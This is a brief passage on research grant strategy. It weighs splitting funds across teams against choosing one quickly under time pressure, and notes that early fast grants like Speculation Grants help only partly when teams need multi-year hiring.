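Time pressure therefore favours splitting, unless set-up costs or salaries make small grants useless. Then the funder may have to choose one team quickly, at a greater risk of picking the wrong one. A fast early grant avoids some of this conflict between speed and careful selection if the team can begin its main research while the funder decides whether to give more. Speculation Grants work this way, but a team that must hire people for several years may not be able to start with only a few months' money.
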